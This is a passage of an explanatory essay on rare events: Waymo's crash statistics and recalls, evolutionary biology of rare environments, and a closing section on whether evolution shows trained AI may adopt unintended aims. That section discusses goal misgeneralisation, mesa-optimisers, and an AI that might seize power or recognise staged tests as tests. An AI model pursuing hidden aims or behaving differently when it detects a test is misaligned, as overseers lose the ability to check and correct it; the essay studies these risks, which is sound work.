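The 275-million-mile requirement applies only if there are no deaths. It rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 710 million with three. Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of deaths, but its figures imply about three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require data on 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles to collect if the rate matched that of human drivers. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than 40 years to drive that far.

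The national death rate may also be the wrong standard for city streets. In the areas and on the types of road that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six per 271.3 million miles. One fatal crash or none over that distance would be good evidence that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers, but three would not. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare deaths. The 50 million miles in the IIHS study included no fatal crashes, but drivers with the average human rate would have had about a one in three chance of having none.

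### Dead traffic lights, school buses, floods and closed lanes

The backlog in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 arose because Waymo's cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to cross a junction with dead traffic lights. The cars held up traffic while they waited. Delays can grow quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose 50 workers can each answer two requests a minute, and requests arrive at 150 a minute instead of the usual 50. After an hour, 3,000 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one waits half an hour for an answer. Waymo said afterwards that it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross such junctions more decisively, a change that only another large power cut can fully test.

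School buses are a more ordinary problem. Drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars drove past such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to check whether the fix worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March.

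The problem returned, but these counts don't show whether it became less frequent. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in the four areas they had served longest in the first half of 2026, compared with 170.7 million in all the years before. Most incidents could therefore have come after the update even if the rate per mile fell.

Waymo's cars have had trouble with floods in more than one place. Waymo issued a recall after one of its cars drove into floodwater in April 2026. By late July, Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) was linking to a report that Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta because its cars could not handle flooding. Suspending service keeps the cars out of floods but does not improve their ability to handle them.

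The most serious regulatory action so far is California's ban on Waymo cars on the state's freeways, which the Department of Motor Vehicles imposed from 11 November 2026. On 5 November, three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, Associated Press). In another incident, a car tried to pass police officers who were deliberately slowing traffic. The department cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere, its second halt to freeway rides in California that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

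Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and for not staying stopped when police directed them by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the closed-lane fault had caused no reported collisions or injuries, and Waymo was still working on a remedy.

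### Which part of the system failed

A driverless car combines learned models with detailed maps, traffic rules and remote support. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes large learned models that turn data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar into a proposed path. A separate layer, which also uses AI, checks the path against traffic laws and physical limits. The maps describe the road in advance, and the car's sensors have to detect anything new, such as a detour.

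The cars already had a suitable procedure for dead traffic lights, so the power cut mainly exposed a weakness in remote support. In the flood, the car may have misjudged the depth or made a bad decision, and either error could have come from a learned model or a fixed rule.

The public evidence is even less conclusive about the causes of the other two cases. A car might enter a closed lane because it doesn't recognise the cones, because it recognises them but misunderstands what they mean, or because its map shows the lane as open and it gives the cones too little weight. A car might pass a school bus because it fails to notice the stop arm, or because going round a large stationary vehicle is usually right. If the checking layer was running in these cases, it also failed to stop the car.

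These incidents are therefore evidence of how whole systems behave, but only indirect evidence of how learned models behave in rare situations. A learned model could be worse than the record suggests if other parts of the system catch its mistakes, or better if those parts cause some of the failures.

### How developers prepare for rare events

Running a large fleet is one way to find rare events. A fleet that drives about 3.5 million miles a week meets a once-in-a-million-miles situation three or four times a week. Engineers can't watch every recording, so Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic to flag poor driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. This lets engineers concentrate on the hardest cases. But they may miss a case that the Critic doesn't recognise as poor driving.

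Developers can turn one recorded event into many simulated ones by changing details such as the weather, the speeds and the positions of other vehicles. The simplest method replays the recording while the software drives a simulated car through it, so the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements even if the simulated car brakes or swerves. In *closed-loop simulation*, which Waymo prefers, the other vehicles react to the simulated car. If a vehicle cuts across three lanes and the simulated car brakes hard, the vehicle behind the simulated car also has to respond. Developers can therefore test the consequences of an action and train the software on them, and they can give a rare event much more weight in training than it would have based on its frequency on the road.

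Simulation can also provide some evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but human drivers had caused all of these crashes, so the simulations can't show whether the software makes mistakes that a person would rarely make.

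A simulator also has to represent the event accurately. A car will not learn when to turn back from a flooded road, even over a billion simulated miles, if the simulator contains no floods or models deep water as a wet road.

Developers also limit where and when the cars operate. In a new city, Waymo tests first on closed courses and then, in phases, on public roads. Its service areas have had little snow, and until recently it kept driverless cars off freeways. Such limits reduce the situations the system has to handle, but they work only if someone notices when conditions go beyond them. A street can flood within minutes, and software that has to recognise the flood faces the same difficulties as any other detector of unfamiliar inputs.

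### One event, many cars

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats every mile as an independent trial. This is reasonable for a collision that depends on the timing of one pedestrian and one car, but not for a power cut or a storm, which can put hundreds of cars in the same unusual situation on the same day.

For such events, mileage matters less than the number of separate events. Waymo's service in its five main areas adds up to roughly 16 years: about six in Phoenix, four in San Francisco, three in Los Angeles, two in Austin and one in Atlanta. Suppose a kind of city-wide emergency that would disable the fleet has not yet happened in any of them. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on its frequency is 3/16 a year in each city, or about one every five years. Across the 15 cities where Waymo now operates, the upper limit would be about three a year. If Waymo had run ten times as many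 cars on the same streets over the same period, they would have driven ten times as many miles, but this limit would be the same.

The same problem affects estimates based on failures that did happen. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic signals during the San Francisco power cut, but all those crossings came from a single event, and the next large power cut could differ in weather, traffic or mobile-phone coverage.

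Cars that run the same software can fail in the same way, even when no single event affects them all. When one human driver misunderstands a road closure, most others would probably still understand it. When Waymo found the closed-lane fault, it had to recall its whole fleet. However, a successful update also improves every car at once, while human drivers have to learn separately.

### What crash totals leave out

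A crash rate is an average, so a low one can hide complete failure in a rare situation. If a situation occurred once in 100 million miles and always led to an injury crash, it would add only about three crashes to the 183 or so in Waymo's record, far too few to notice in the total.

Crash data also leave out dangerous mistakes that don't cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed-lane fault, so neither would have raised its crash rate. The public learned of them through police, regulators and people with cameras. Mistakes that nobody outside the company sees are less likely to become known.

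Waymo also pools the miles driven by many versions of its software, because dividing them by version would leave too few for reliable comparisons. A long record is good evidence about a new version only if the update hasn't introduced a new fault. The published comparison covers only surface streets, so it provides little evidence about the freeway driving that California has banned.

Other companies' records are harder to interpret because they publish little or no mileage. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes by driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate. The crash that did most to end Cruise's programme was very unusual. In October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged them along the road.

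## How natural selection shapes traits for rare environments

Living things also face conditions that their ancestors rarely or never met. Natural selection changes a population because individuals with some gene variants leave more surviving offspring than others. If a variant matters only in a severe drought, selection makes it more or less common only during one. Biologists have worked out how much such rare conditions influence evolution, and have tested parts of the theory on plants, animals and simulated organisms.

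### Relaxed selection

An organism's *fitness* is the number of surviving offspring it leaves, usually measured relative to others in the population. Suppose a gene variant changes fitness by a proportion *s*, but only when the gene is active, which happens in a fraction φ of individuals. Its average effect is φ*s*, so selection acts on it about as strongly as on a variant that always changes fitness by φ*s*. Biologists call this weakening *relaxed selection*.

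Chance also changes how common a variant is, because some individuals leave more offspring for reasons unrelated to their genes. Its effect depends on the *effective population size* *N*, the size of an idealised population in which chance would have the same effect. In most animals and plants, *N* individuals carry 2*N* copies of each gene, and chance alone takes on the order of 2*N* generations to make a common variant universal or eliminate it. Over that time, an advantage of φ*s* per generation adds up to about 2*N*φ*s*. Selection has a marked influence only if this total exceeds about 1, so chance dominates when φ*s* is below about 1/(2*N*).

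For example, if *s* = 0.01, φ = 0.001 and *N* = 10,000, then φ*s* is 10⁻⁵, below the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁵. By a standard formula, a new harmful variant would then spread to the whole population about 81% as often as a variant with no effect. If the gene were active in every individual, φ*s* would be 200 times the threshold, and the harmful variant would almost never spread.

Selection can keep a harmful variant rare even when its gene is seldom active, if the harm is severe enough. If the variant halves fitness when the gene is active, φ*s* is ten times the threshold. In a population of millions, selection also acts on the milder variant, but less effectively than if the gene were always active. If new mutations produce the milder variant in one gene copy in a million each generation, it settles at a frequency of about 10%, rather than 0.01%.

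Many genes serve both common and rare traits, which gives the rare ones some protection. Wang and DuBose (2025), in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes*, modelled this with a number *r*, the share of a gene's activity that serves the rare trait. If the same version of the gene is best for both traits, the strength of selection on it is proportional to

[φ*r*² + (1 − *r*)²] / (1 + φ)

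With φ = 0.001, selection is about 250 times stronger on a gene that serves both traits equally (*r* = ½) than on one that serves only the rare trait (*r* = 1). In simulations, rare traits that shared more of their genes with common ones decayed more slowly. But when *r* could evolve, the two traits readily separated while the rare one was unused, and the rare one then decayed faster.

### A test on thousands of plant genes

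Roberts and Josephs (2023), in *Weaker selection on genes with treatment-specific expression*, looked for relaxed selection in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that many laboratories study. They combined 24,101 sequencing runs from 306 studies, which recorded how active each gene was under more than 200 treatments, such as cold or infection. Each gene received a specificity score:

τ = [(1 − *x*₁/*x*ₘₐₓ) + (1 − *x*₂/*x*ₘₐₓ) + …] / (*n* − 1)

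Here *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the gene's average activity in each of *n* treatments, and *x*ₘₐₓ is the highest of them. A gene equally active in all treatments scores 0, and one active in only a single treatment scores 1.

The researchers then counted mutations that alter the gene's protein. Most such mutations are harmful, so they should build up where selection is weak. Among genes measured in leaves, the most specific quarter had 2.4 times as many of these differences from a related species as the least specific quarter, and 2.3 times as much variation within the species. Selection for new protein versions could also increase the differences between species, but two measures designed to detect it were only very weakly related to specificity.

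The most specific genes may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers controlled for each gene's average activity, length, chemical composition and specificity to particular tissues. The correlation between specificity and each count of mutations was then 0.10. After they corrected for technical differences between studies, it rose to 0.13 for differences between species and 0.16 for variation within the species. These correlations are highly unlikely to be due to chance, but they are small, and even the largest accounts for less than 3% of the variation between genes.

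When the researchers restricted the data to five treatments that covered every tissue, the pattern appeared in flowers and fruit but generally not elsewhere, perhaps because five treatments are too few to measure specificity well. Causation may also run the other way, with weaker selection on a gene allowing its activity to become more specialised. The number of laboratory treatments that activate a gene is only a rough guide to φ, because a wild plant may meet some of those conditions every week. The study therefore supports the predicted direction of the effect more strongly than it supports the formula φ*s*.

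Researchers have found similar patterns in other organisms. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* reports more variation in genes that are active only under some conditions, whether or not they are involved in social behaviour. Male horned beetles grow into different forms depending on their nutrition. *Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Developmental Plasticity in Horned Beetles* reports that genes whose activity differs between the forms have diverged more than genes with shared activity.

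### Disasters that strike a whole generation

A rare condition may affect one individual in 1,000 in every generation, or the whole population once in 1,000 generations. The difference matters little for a variant with a small effect, but it matters greatly when the condition is a disaster. When a whole generation shares an environment, the yearly fitness values are multiplied together, so long-run growth depends on their *geometric mean*, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* yearly values.

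A population that multiplies by 1.1 in 99 years out of 100 and by 0 in the other goes extinct, even though its average fitness is 1.089. Its size after the century depends on the product of the yearly multipliers, which is zero. If it multiplied by 0.01 in the bad year instead, it would grow about 125-fold over the century, though its average fitness would be only 0.0001 higher. If the disaster killed a random 1% of individuals every year, the population would grow by 8.9% a year, which matches the average of 1.089.

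Some organisms lower their average fitness in a way that reduces its variation and improves their long-run growth, which biologists call *bet hedging*. The classic example is a desert plant that lives for a single season and leaves some of its seeds dormant in the soil, even when conditions are good for germinating. Suppose each seed that germinates leaves five seeds in a wet year and none in a drought, while 90% of dormant seeds survive any year. If a share *h* of the seeds stay dormant, the population multiplies by 5(1 − *h*) + 0.9*h* in a wet year and by 0.9*h* in a drought. The value of *h* with the highest geometric mean depends on how often droughts occur:

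| Frequency of drought | Best share of seeds to keep dormant |
|---|---|
| One year in 2 | 61% |
| One year in 10 | 12% |
| One year in 100 | 1.2% |

A population with no dormant seeds would die out in the first drought. But between droughts, selection works against dormancy. In the last case, plants that germinate all their seeds grow about 1% faster in wet years than plants that keep 1.2% dormant. Their numbers relative to the others would rise 2.7-fold over 99 wet years and about 150-fold over 500. By then, a small population might have lost the dormant type altogether.

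Field studies have clearly demonstrated bet hedging in annual plants of the Sonoran Desert, according to *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals*. Gremer and Venable found that species whose success after germination varies more from year to year keep a larger share of their seeds in the soil, as the theory predicts. *Partial protection from fluctuating selection* offers a different explanation, in which the seed bank comes before the variable success. Having many seeds safe in the soil protects a plant's lineage in bad years, so selection may favour traits that do very well in good years and badly in others.

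The geometric mean also does not always predict which strategy will survive in a small population, where a run of bad luck can eliminate even the better one. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* finds that survival also depends on how much growth varies.

### Evolved systems that cope with new conditions

A dormant seed can survive a drought without detecting it in advance. It would also survive a plague of insects that eat seedlings, even if its ancestors never encountered one. Most traits are less general, and biologists have used simulations to study when past selection prepares a population for new conditions.

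In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved small logic circuits with four inputs, using an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates candidate solutions and copies the best ones. One goal was to output "yes" if the first two inputs differed or the last two differed. This goal stayed fixed in some runs, while in others it changed every 20 generations to a related goal, such as "yes" if the first two inputs matched or the last two differed. After a few thousand generations, the circuits in the changing runs could often adapt to a familiar goal within a single generation, through one or two mutations.

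The researchers then set 20 goals with the same overall structure but one part that was new to the circuits. Circuits from the changing runs adapted faster than those from the fixed runs, and when the two kinds competed, descendants of the changing-run circuits took over about 70% of the time. On randomly chosen goals, the two kinds did equally well. In a second model, based on the folding of RNA molecules, a history of changing goals helped with new combinations of familiar parts but not with new parts. The circuits did not solve the new goals at once, and in both models the advantage was faster adaptation over later generations.

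Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, studied what conditions allow this kind of preparation to evolve. They simulated networks of genes that control the development of an insect-like body with four features, such as antennae and front wings. Selection favoured three body patterns in turn, from a family of eight that combined the same features. The researchers then held each evolved network fixed, started development from random gene activity, and recorded which patterns it tended to produce.

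The result depended on how quickly the environment changed. When the favoured pattern changed every two generations, the network settled on a compromise that matched none of the three. When it changed every four million generations, the network produced only the first pattern. When it changed every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three familiar patterns and, less often, three new ones from the same family, but no rate of change led to all eight patterns in the family.

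Random variation in the favoured patterns helped slightly, as did a fitness penalty for strong connections between genes. A fixed penalty for every connection worked much better. Networks that evolved under it produced all eight patterns, although selection had favoured only three. If the penalty was too high, the networks captured nothing about their environments. The fixed penalty probably worked so well because the features in this family vary independently, so connections between them mostly reflect coincidences in the three favoured patterns. Without the penalty, networks that evolved for longer fitted the favoured patterns better but the unseen ones worse.

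Brun-Usan, Thies and Watson (2020), in *How to fit in*, studied whether an individual cell can respond well to conditions that are new to its lineage. Their simulated cells evolved to switch a gene on or off in response to combinations of chemical signals. Simple rules, such as "switch on when the first signal is present", evolved more readily than complex ones, such as "switch on when exactly one of two signals is present". When the right rule was simple, cells could respond correctly to combinations that none of their ancestors had encountered.

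In *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, Frank (2026) proposes that larger gene networks generalise better. Frank draws on double descent, the second fall in error seen in very large machine learning models, and predicts that yeast should generalise more than bacteria, multicellular organisms more than single cells, and old gene circuits more than recent ones.

The paper presents no new data and assumes that mutation and selection, like the training of large models, tend to find simple, smooth solutions. Kouvaris and colleagues found that their networks generalised best when each connection was penalised, which complicates the hypothesis because Frank argues that biology penalises complexity only weakly. Both could be right, since a large network can have few connections per gene. Comparing yeast with bacteria would be a difficult test because they differ in much more than network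 size.

### Evolutionary traps

Animals usually can't measure directly how well their young will survive in a place, so they rely on cues that were reliable in the past. In an *evolutionary trap*, the environment has changed so that a once reliable cue leads to a harmful choice. Some aquatic insects, for example, find water by the polarised light it reflects. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* describes how some roads and buildings reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do, so insects lay their eggs there and the eggs die.

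To identify a trap, researchers have to show both that animals prefer a habitat and that they survive or reproduce less well there. A large population in a poor habitat is not enough, since the animals may have had nowhere better to go. *The Invasive Plant, Alliaria petiolata, Is an Ecological Trap* shows both for a North American butterfly that lays eggs on the plant, sometimes in preference to its usual hosts, even though its caterpillars can't survive on it.

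Singer and Parmesan (2018), in *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response to an exotic resource*, documented a large, isolated population of the butterfly *Euphydryas editha* in a western North American meadow where cattle ranching had introduced a European plantain. Unusually, more caterpillars survived on the new plant from the start than on the short-lived native plant that the butterflies had been using. In the 1980s, researchers observed the butterflies evolving a preference for the plantain. In 1993, Singer and Parmesan warned that the insects could come to depend on a type of farming that people might abandon faster than butterflies can evolve.

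By 2005, the butterflies depended entirely on the plantain. The cattle left that year, and tall grass grew up around the plants. The shade cooled the insects, which need warmth, and the population died out. The native plant grew in drier spots that the change did not affect, so the population could have survived if some butterflies had still used it. Selection had increased the butterflies' fitness for decades, but it had also removed this variety in their behaviour. The tall grass soon died back, and in 2013 and 2014 butterflies that fed only on the native plant recolonised the meadow.

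A trap can also develop without any change in the habitats. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, kept spider mites on tomato plants and tried to breed populations with different preferences. In each of ten generations, they placed 100 females from each population between a tomato leaf and a cucumber leaf, waited 24 hours, and bred only from those on the required plant. The required plant was tomato for four populations and cucumber for four others, and it alternated for another four.

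The mites' preferences did not evolve. On average, all three groups kept choosing cucumber, perhaps because the population had too little inherited variation in preference. At the start, the mites reproduced about equally well on both plants, but by the end they did better on tomato, so their preference for cucumber had become harmful. Mortier and Bonte think chance genetic changes reduced performance on cucumber, while selection in the mites' tomato environment maintained their ability to live on tomato. They measured reproduction in small samples, with only eight females from the original population at the start.

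Some insects thrive on an introduced plant because traits that evolved for other hosts happen to suit it, so not every new resource becomes an ecological trap. In a model from *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015), traps did the most harm when they were very attractive, greatly reduced fitness and made up a large share of the available habitat.

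### Selective breeding and evolutionary algorithms

The mite experiment was also a small case of selective breeding, in which people decide which individuals reproduce. The trait the researchers selected for stayed the same, while one they did not select for got worse.

Breeders often treat performance in two environments as two traits with a genetic correlation *r*. If performance is equally variable and equally heritable in both environments, breeding that raises it by 10 units in the first changes it by about 10*r* units in the second. That is a gain of about 6 units if *r* is 0.6 and a loss of about 2 if *r* is −0.2. Breeders cannot estimate *r* from records in the first environment alone, so they have to raise related animals or plants in both.

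Evolutionary algorithms can show how quickly populations lose the ability to adapt when conditions stay constant. Parter and colleagues evolved circuits under a fixed goal and then changed it. These circuits needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt as circuits returning to a goal they had evolved under before. The more adaptable circuits usually contained more logic gates than their current goal required. When the researchers stopped changing the goal and slightly favoured smaller circuits, most of this adaptability disappeared within a few tens of generations.

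## What evolution does and does not tell us about trained AI

People debating AI cite humans more often than any other evolved organism. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, yet few people today try to leave as many as they can. Some researchers take this as a warning that an AI trained to pursue an aim may not adopt it. Others think evolution and AI training are too different for the comparison to be useful.

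### The argument from human evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an internal objective. A training algorithm is an optimiser, because it searches for parameters that reduce the loss. It may produce a model that is also an optimiser, which the paper calls a *mesa-optimiser*. If a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, then:

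- training chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on the *training* objective
- the model chooses the policy that scores best on its *own* objective

Training tests a model's objective only through the behaviour that objective produces, which makes goal misgeneralisation possible. For example, if every door in training is red, an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to seek red things instead.

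In the analogy, natural selection corresponds to the training algorithm and the human brain to the mesa-optimiser. Selection tends to favour *inclusive genetic fitness*, the number of copies of its genes that an individual passes on through its own offspring and by helping relatives. People instead pursue food, company, sex and comfort, which accompanied reproduction in ancestral conditions and are much easier to act on. A child who cared only about fitness would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. It would also need an inborn concept of genes, because early humans could not have learned from their senses that genes exist.

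Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use evolution as an analogy for AI training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sweet and fatty food led people to eat healthily until technology gave them fast food and Oreos. Economist Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) paraphrases the book as claiming that, from knowing how selection or training produced a mind, you can predict little about what it will want in other conditions. For example, it would have been hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, the artificial sweetener sucralose, or sex with contraception.

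The argument also needs a reason to expect that training will produce a system with aims, since plants do well without any. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that varied environments favour systems that search for good actions. In their toy model, training can supply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of policies still in the running. It has to divide these bits among *N* situations that all require different behaviour. A built-in search procedure adds *x* bits in every situation but costs *f*(*x*) bits to create, so each situation receives

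(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000 bits, and a search procedure uses 500 of them but adds 10 bits in each situation. Search lowers the amount each situation receives from 100 bits to 60 if there are ten situations, but raises it from 10 to 15 if there are 100. Search also works in situations that training never covered, but the system's own objective then determines what it searches for.

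Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they do not expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny.

### Whether selection has a target

One objection is that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a target. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths lets all the pale ones breed but only half of the dark ones. Pale moths then have twice the fitness of dark ones, but the breeder was selecting for colour. Natural selection also favours particular traits, and which ones depends on conditions. England's peppered moths became darker when soot blackened the trees, then paler again when the air became cleaner.

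On this view, selection gave our ancestors a mixture of desires, including a desire for children, and most people still have those desires. Some foraging peoples limited their families by infanticide long before modern contraception, so putting other things ahead of having more children is not new. An AI trained consistently towards one aim might therefore keep that aim better than humans kept theirs.

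Defenders of the analogy reply that it requires only that drives persist after their consequences change, not that selection has a target. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that sperm banks have to pay donors, although donating is an easy way to have many genetic children. They also imagine a safe treatment that prevents all illness by replacing the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery. They expect most parents would eventually accept it, which would show that people care about their children and not about their DNA. This example is weaker than it looks, because selection acts on inherited traits, whatever molecule carries them. If the new machinery also passed on the family's traits, the parents would lose little evolutionary fitness.

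The forum discussion *have we really forsaken natural selection* includes the view that humanity is doing "astonishingly well" by natural selection's standard. One reply is that selection still hasn't produced creatures that reliably pursue fitness when their environment changes.

How far humans have departed from what selection favoured depends on how one describes what it favoured. Most people still want children and look after them, but hardly anyone spreads their genes as widely as possible. The objection that humans still do what selection favoured is only partly reassuring about AI, because training also reinforces particular behaviour, which may not match what the developers intended. For example, the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was still doing what had earned it reward in every training level.

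### Genes build a brain that then learns

The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI's abilities suddenly broaden and its alignment fails to keep up. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) objects that selection shapes the contents of a mind only indirectly. Selection changes genes, which build a brain with some inborn rewards, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. At a conservative two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes one step. Selection also cannot stop someone as they start to learn behaviour that lowers their fitness.

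Pope uses the same figures to explain why human abilities grew so suddenly. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers cannot get a similar speedup by preserving learning that was previously discarded, because they already put most of their computing into a few large training runs.

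Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are more like two training runs with the same design and different data than one system trained in one environment and deployed in another, because someone born today learns in today's world. To repeat evolution's result, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose rewards leave out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised.

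A common reply is that precise control over a network's weights doesn't guarantee the right behaviour in new situations. Training can adjust every weight and still not favour one aim over another if both lead to the same behaviour on every training example.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that evolution and gradient descent are very different processes, but think this makes AI more dangerous. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they note that the human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, and has to specify a whole brain. That is too little to hold a complete guide to when betrayal is advantageous, so the simplest way to make people seem like good friends may have been to make them real ones. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it has less need for a simple solution like sincerity.

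This reply also weakens the original analogy. If human friendship depended on a bottleneck that AI training lacks, human evolution is a poor guide to whether AI will turn out well or badly. Neural networks also have a bias towards simple solutions, but it is unclear how this bias compares with natural selection's.

### The processes side by side

| | Natural selection | Learning within a lifetime | Gradient training |
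|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | How common gene variants are in a population | Connections in one brain, from an inherited starting point | The parameters of one network |
| Information per step | Perhaps a few bits per generation | Unknown, but steps are very frequent | An adjustment to each of up to trillions of parameters |
| Who can inspect the result and change the data | Nobody, except in selective breeding | Parents and teachers, to a limited extent | Developers, who can also examine the network's activations |
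| Weight of a rare event | Its frequency times its effect on fitness, unless it strikes a whole generation | Sometimes very large, since one bad experience can change behaviour for years | Its share of the training data, which developers can increase |
| After conditions change | Selection continues over generations | Learning continues | Learning of the parameters usually stops until developers retrain the model |

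Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection provides a few bits of information per generation. Roughly, choosing which half of a population will breed provides one bit, and choosing one individual in eight provides three. Each step of gradient training provides far more, but much of it may have no bearing on the system's aims. For example, a million mazes with red doors contain a lot of information about navigation but none about whether the doors or their colour matter.

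Developers' ability to run tests may matter more than the amount of information. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to turn on a lamp by pressing a button. An agent whose goal is light and one whose goal is pressing buttons would behave identically in training. A developer who suspects the problem can disconnect the lamp and see whether the agent keeps pressing the button. Natural selection cannot set up such a test, though changing conditions may happen to provide one.

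Trained AI is at a disadvantage to evolved species after conditions change, because a deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed. Selection continues to act on human desires, since people who want more children still tend to have more descendants even when contraception is available. Developers can retrain a model much faster than a species can evolve, but they first have to notice the problem.

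The algorithms also differ. The forum discussion *optimisation selective versus predictive* notes that gradient descent has no pool of competing candidates, and cites work in which an evolutionary method produced different behaviour in a language model than gradient descent did. But both processes make local improvements with little or no foresight, so either can settle on a proxy that works for now.

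### Childhood and dog breeding

Learning within a lifetime is probably a closer comparison to AI training than evolution is. Brains and language models both adjust many connections through prediction and reward, and both learn from a great deal of language. People come to want ice cream after eating and enjoying it, so their desires are closely tied to what rewarded them. This suggests that a learner's values may follow fairly predictably from its rewards.

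However, a child starts with inherited rewards and brain structure that a network lacks. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that love and friendship depended on particular features of our ancestors' genes and way of life, and that most other species turned out differently. Lions, for example, routinely kill one another's cubs. Pope says human learning is more informative about trained AI than evolution is, but not necessarily very informative.

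*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to selective breeding, because breeders choose the environments in which they judge their animals, much as developers choose training data. If careful people bred animals for friendliness over many generations, the animals might well be friendly in a wide range of conditions. But breeders can also produce harmful traits they were not selecting against, such as breathing problems in flat-faced dogs.

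### Evidence from AI itself

Evidence about AI may make all these comparisons unnecessary. Someone forecasting a war's death toll might start with the average for past wars, but facts about the armies involved would soon matter much more. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, one similarly argues that alignment will depend on the details of how AI systems work, so an analogy with evolution can't show that the problem is intractable.

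Experiments have found both good and bad generalisation. CoinRun agents pursued the wrong aim when researchers moved the coin. But training Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas greatly reduced its own misconduct in very different situations. In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking personally, criticised people who treat alignment failures as evidence but ignore successes. He also pointed out that our ancestors could not have aimed at genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, whereas models trained on human text plausibly do learn human ideas of good and bad.

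Defenders of the analogy reply that current experiments can't reproduce the change that worries them most. New technology let people satisfy their desires without reproducing, and a very capable AI might likewise gain options that nobody can safely test, such as seizing power. If researchers staged such an opportunity, the AI might recognise it as a test. This does limit what experiments can show, but evolution can't provide the missing evidence, because it shows how new options changed the behaviour of one species, whose aims no designer had tested or corrected.

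### How far the biological evidence goes

The weakest conclusion is that selecting for something *can* produce a system that does not aim at it. One example is enough to show this, and humans are one if we accept that fitness describes what selection favoured. Many critics of the analogy accept this conclusion, and experiments on goal misgeneralisation now support it directly for AI.

Evolution may be only weak evidence for the stronger conclusion that this *usually* happens. No other animal is known to pursue genetic fitness for its own sake, but these cases all have the same explanation, which is that an animal can't pursue fitness as such without some concept of it. That explanation may not apply to a model that has read about the aim its developers intend.

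The stronger conclusion therefore needs the further premise that training is more likely to select a wrong aim than the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues argue that when training data don't distinguish between many possible aims, most of the aims that fit will be wrong. But the number of wrong aims matters less if inductive bias strongly favours the intended one. Suppose the intended aim and 100 rivals all fit the data. The table shows the chance that training selects the intended aim if each extra bit needed to describe an aim halves its probability.

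| Length of the intended aim's description | Chance of the intended aim |
|---|---|
| Ten bits shorter than each rival's | 91% |
| The same as each rival's | 1% |
| Ten bits longer than each rival's | 0.001% |

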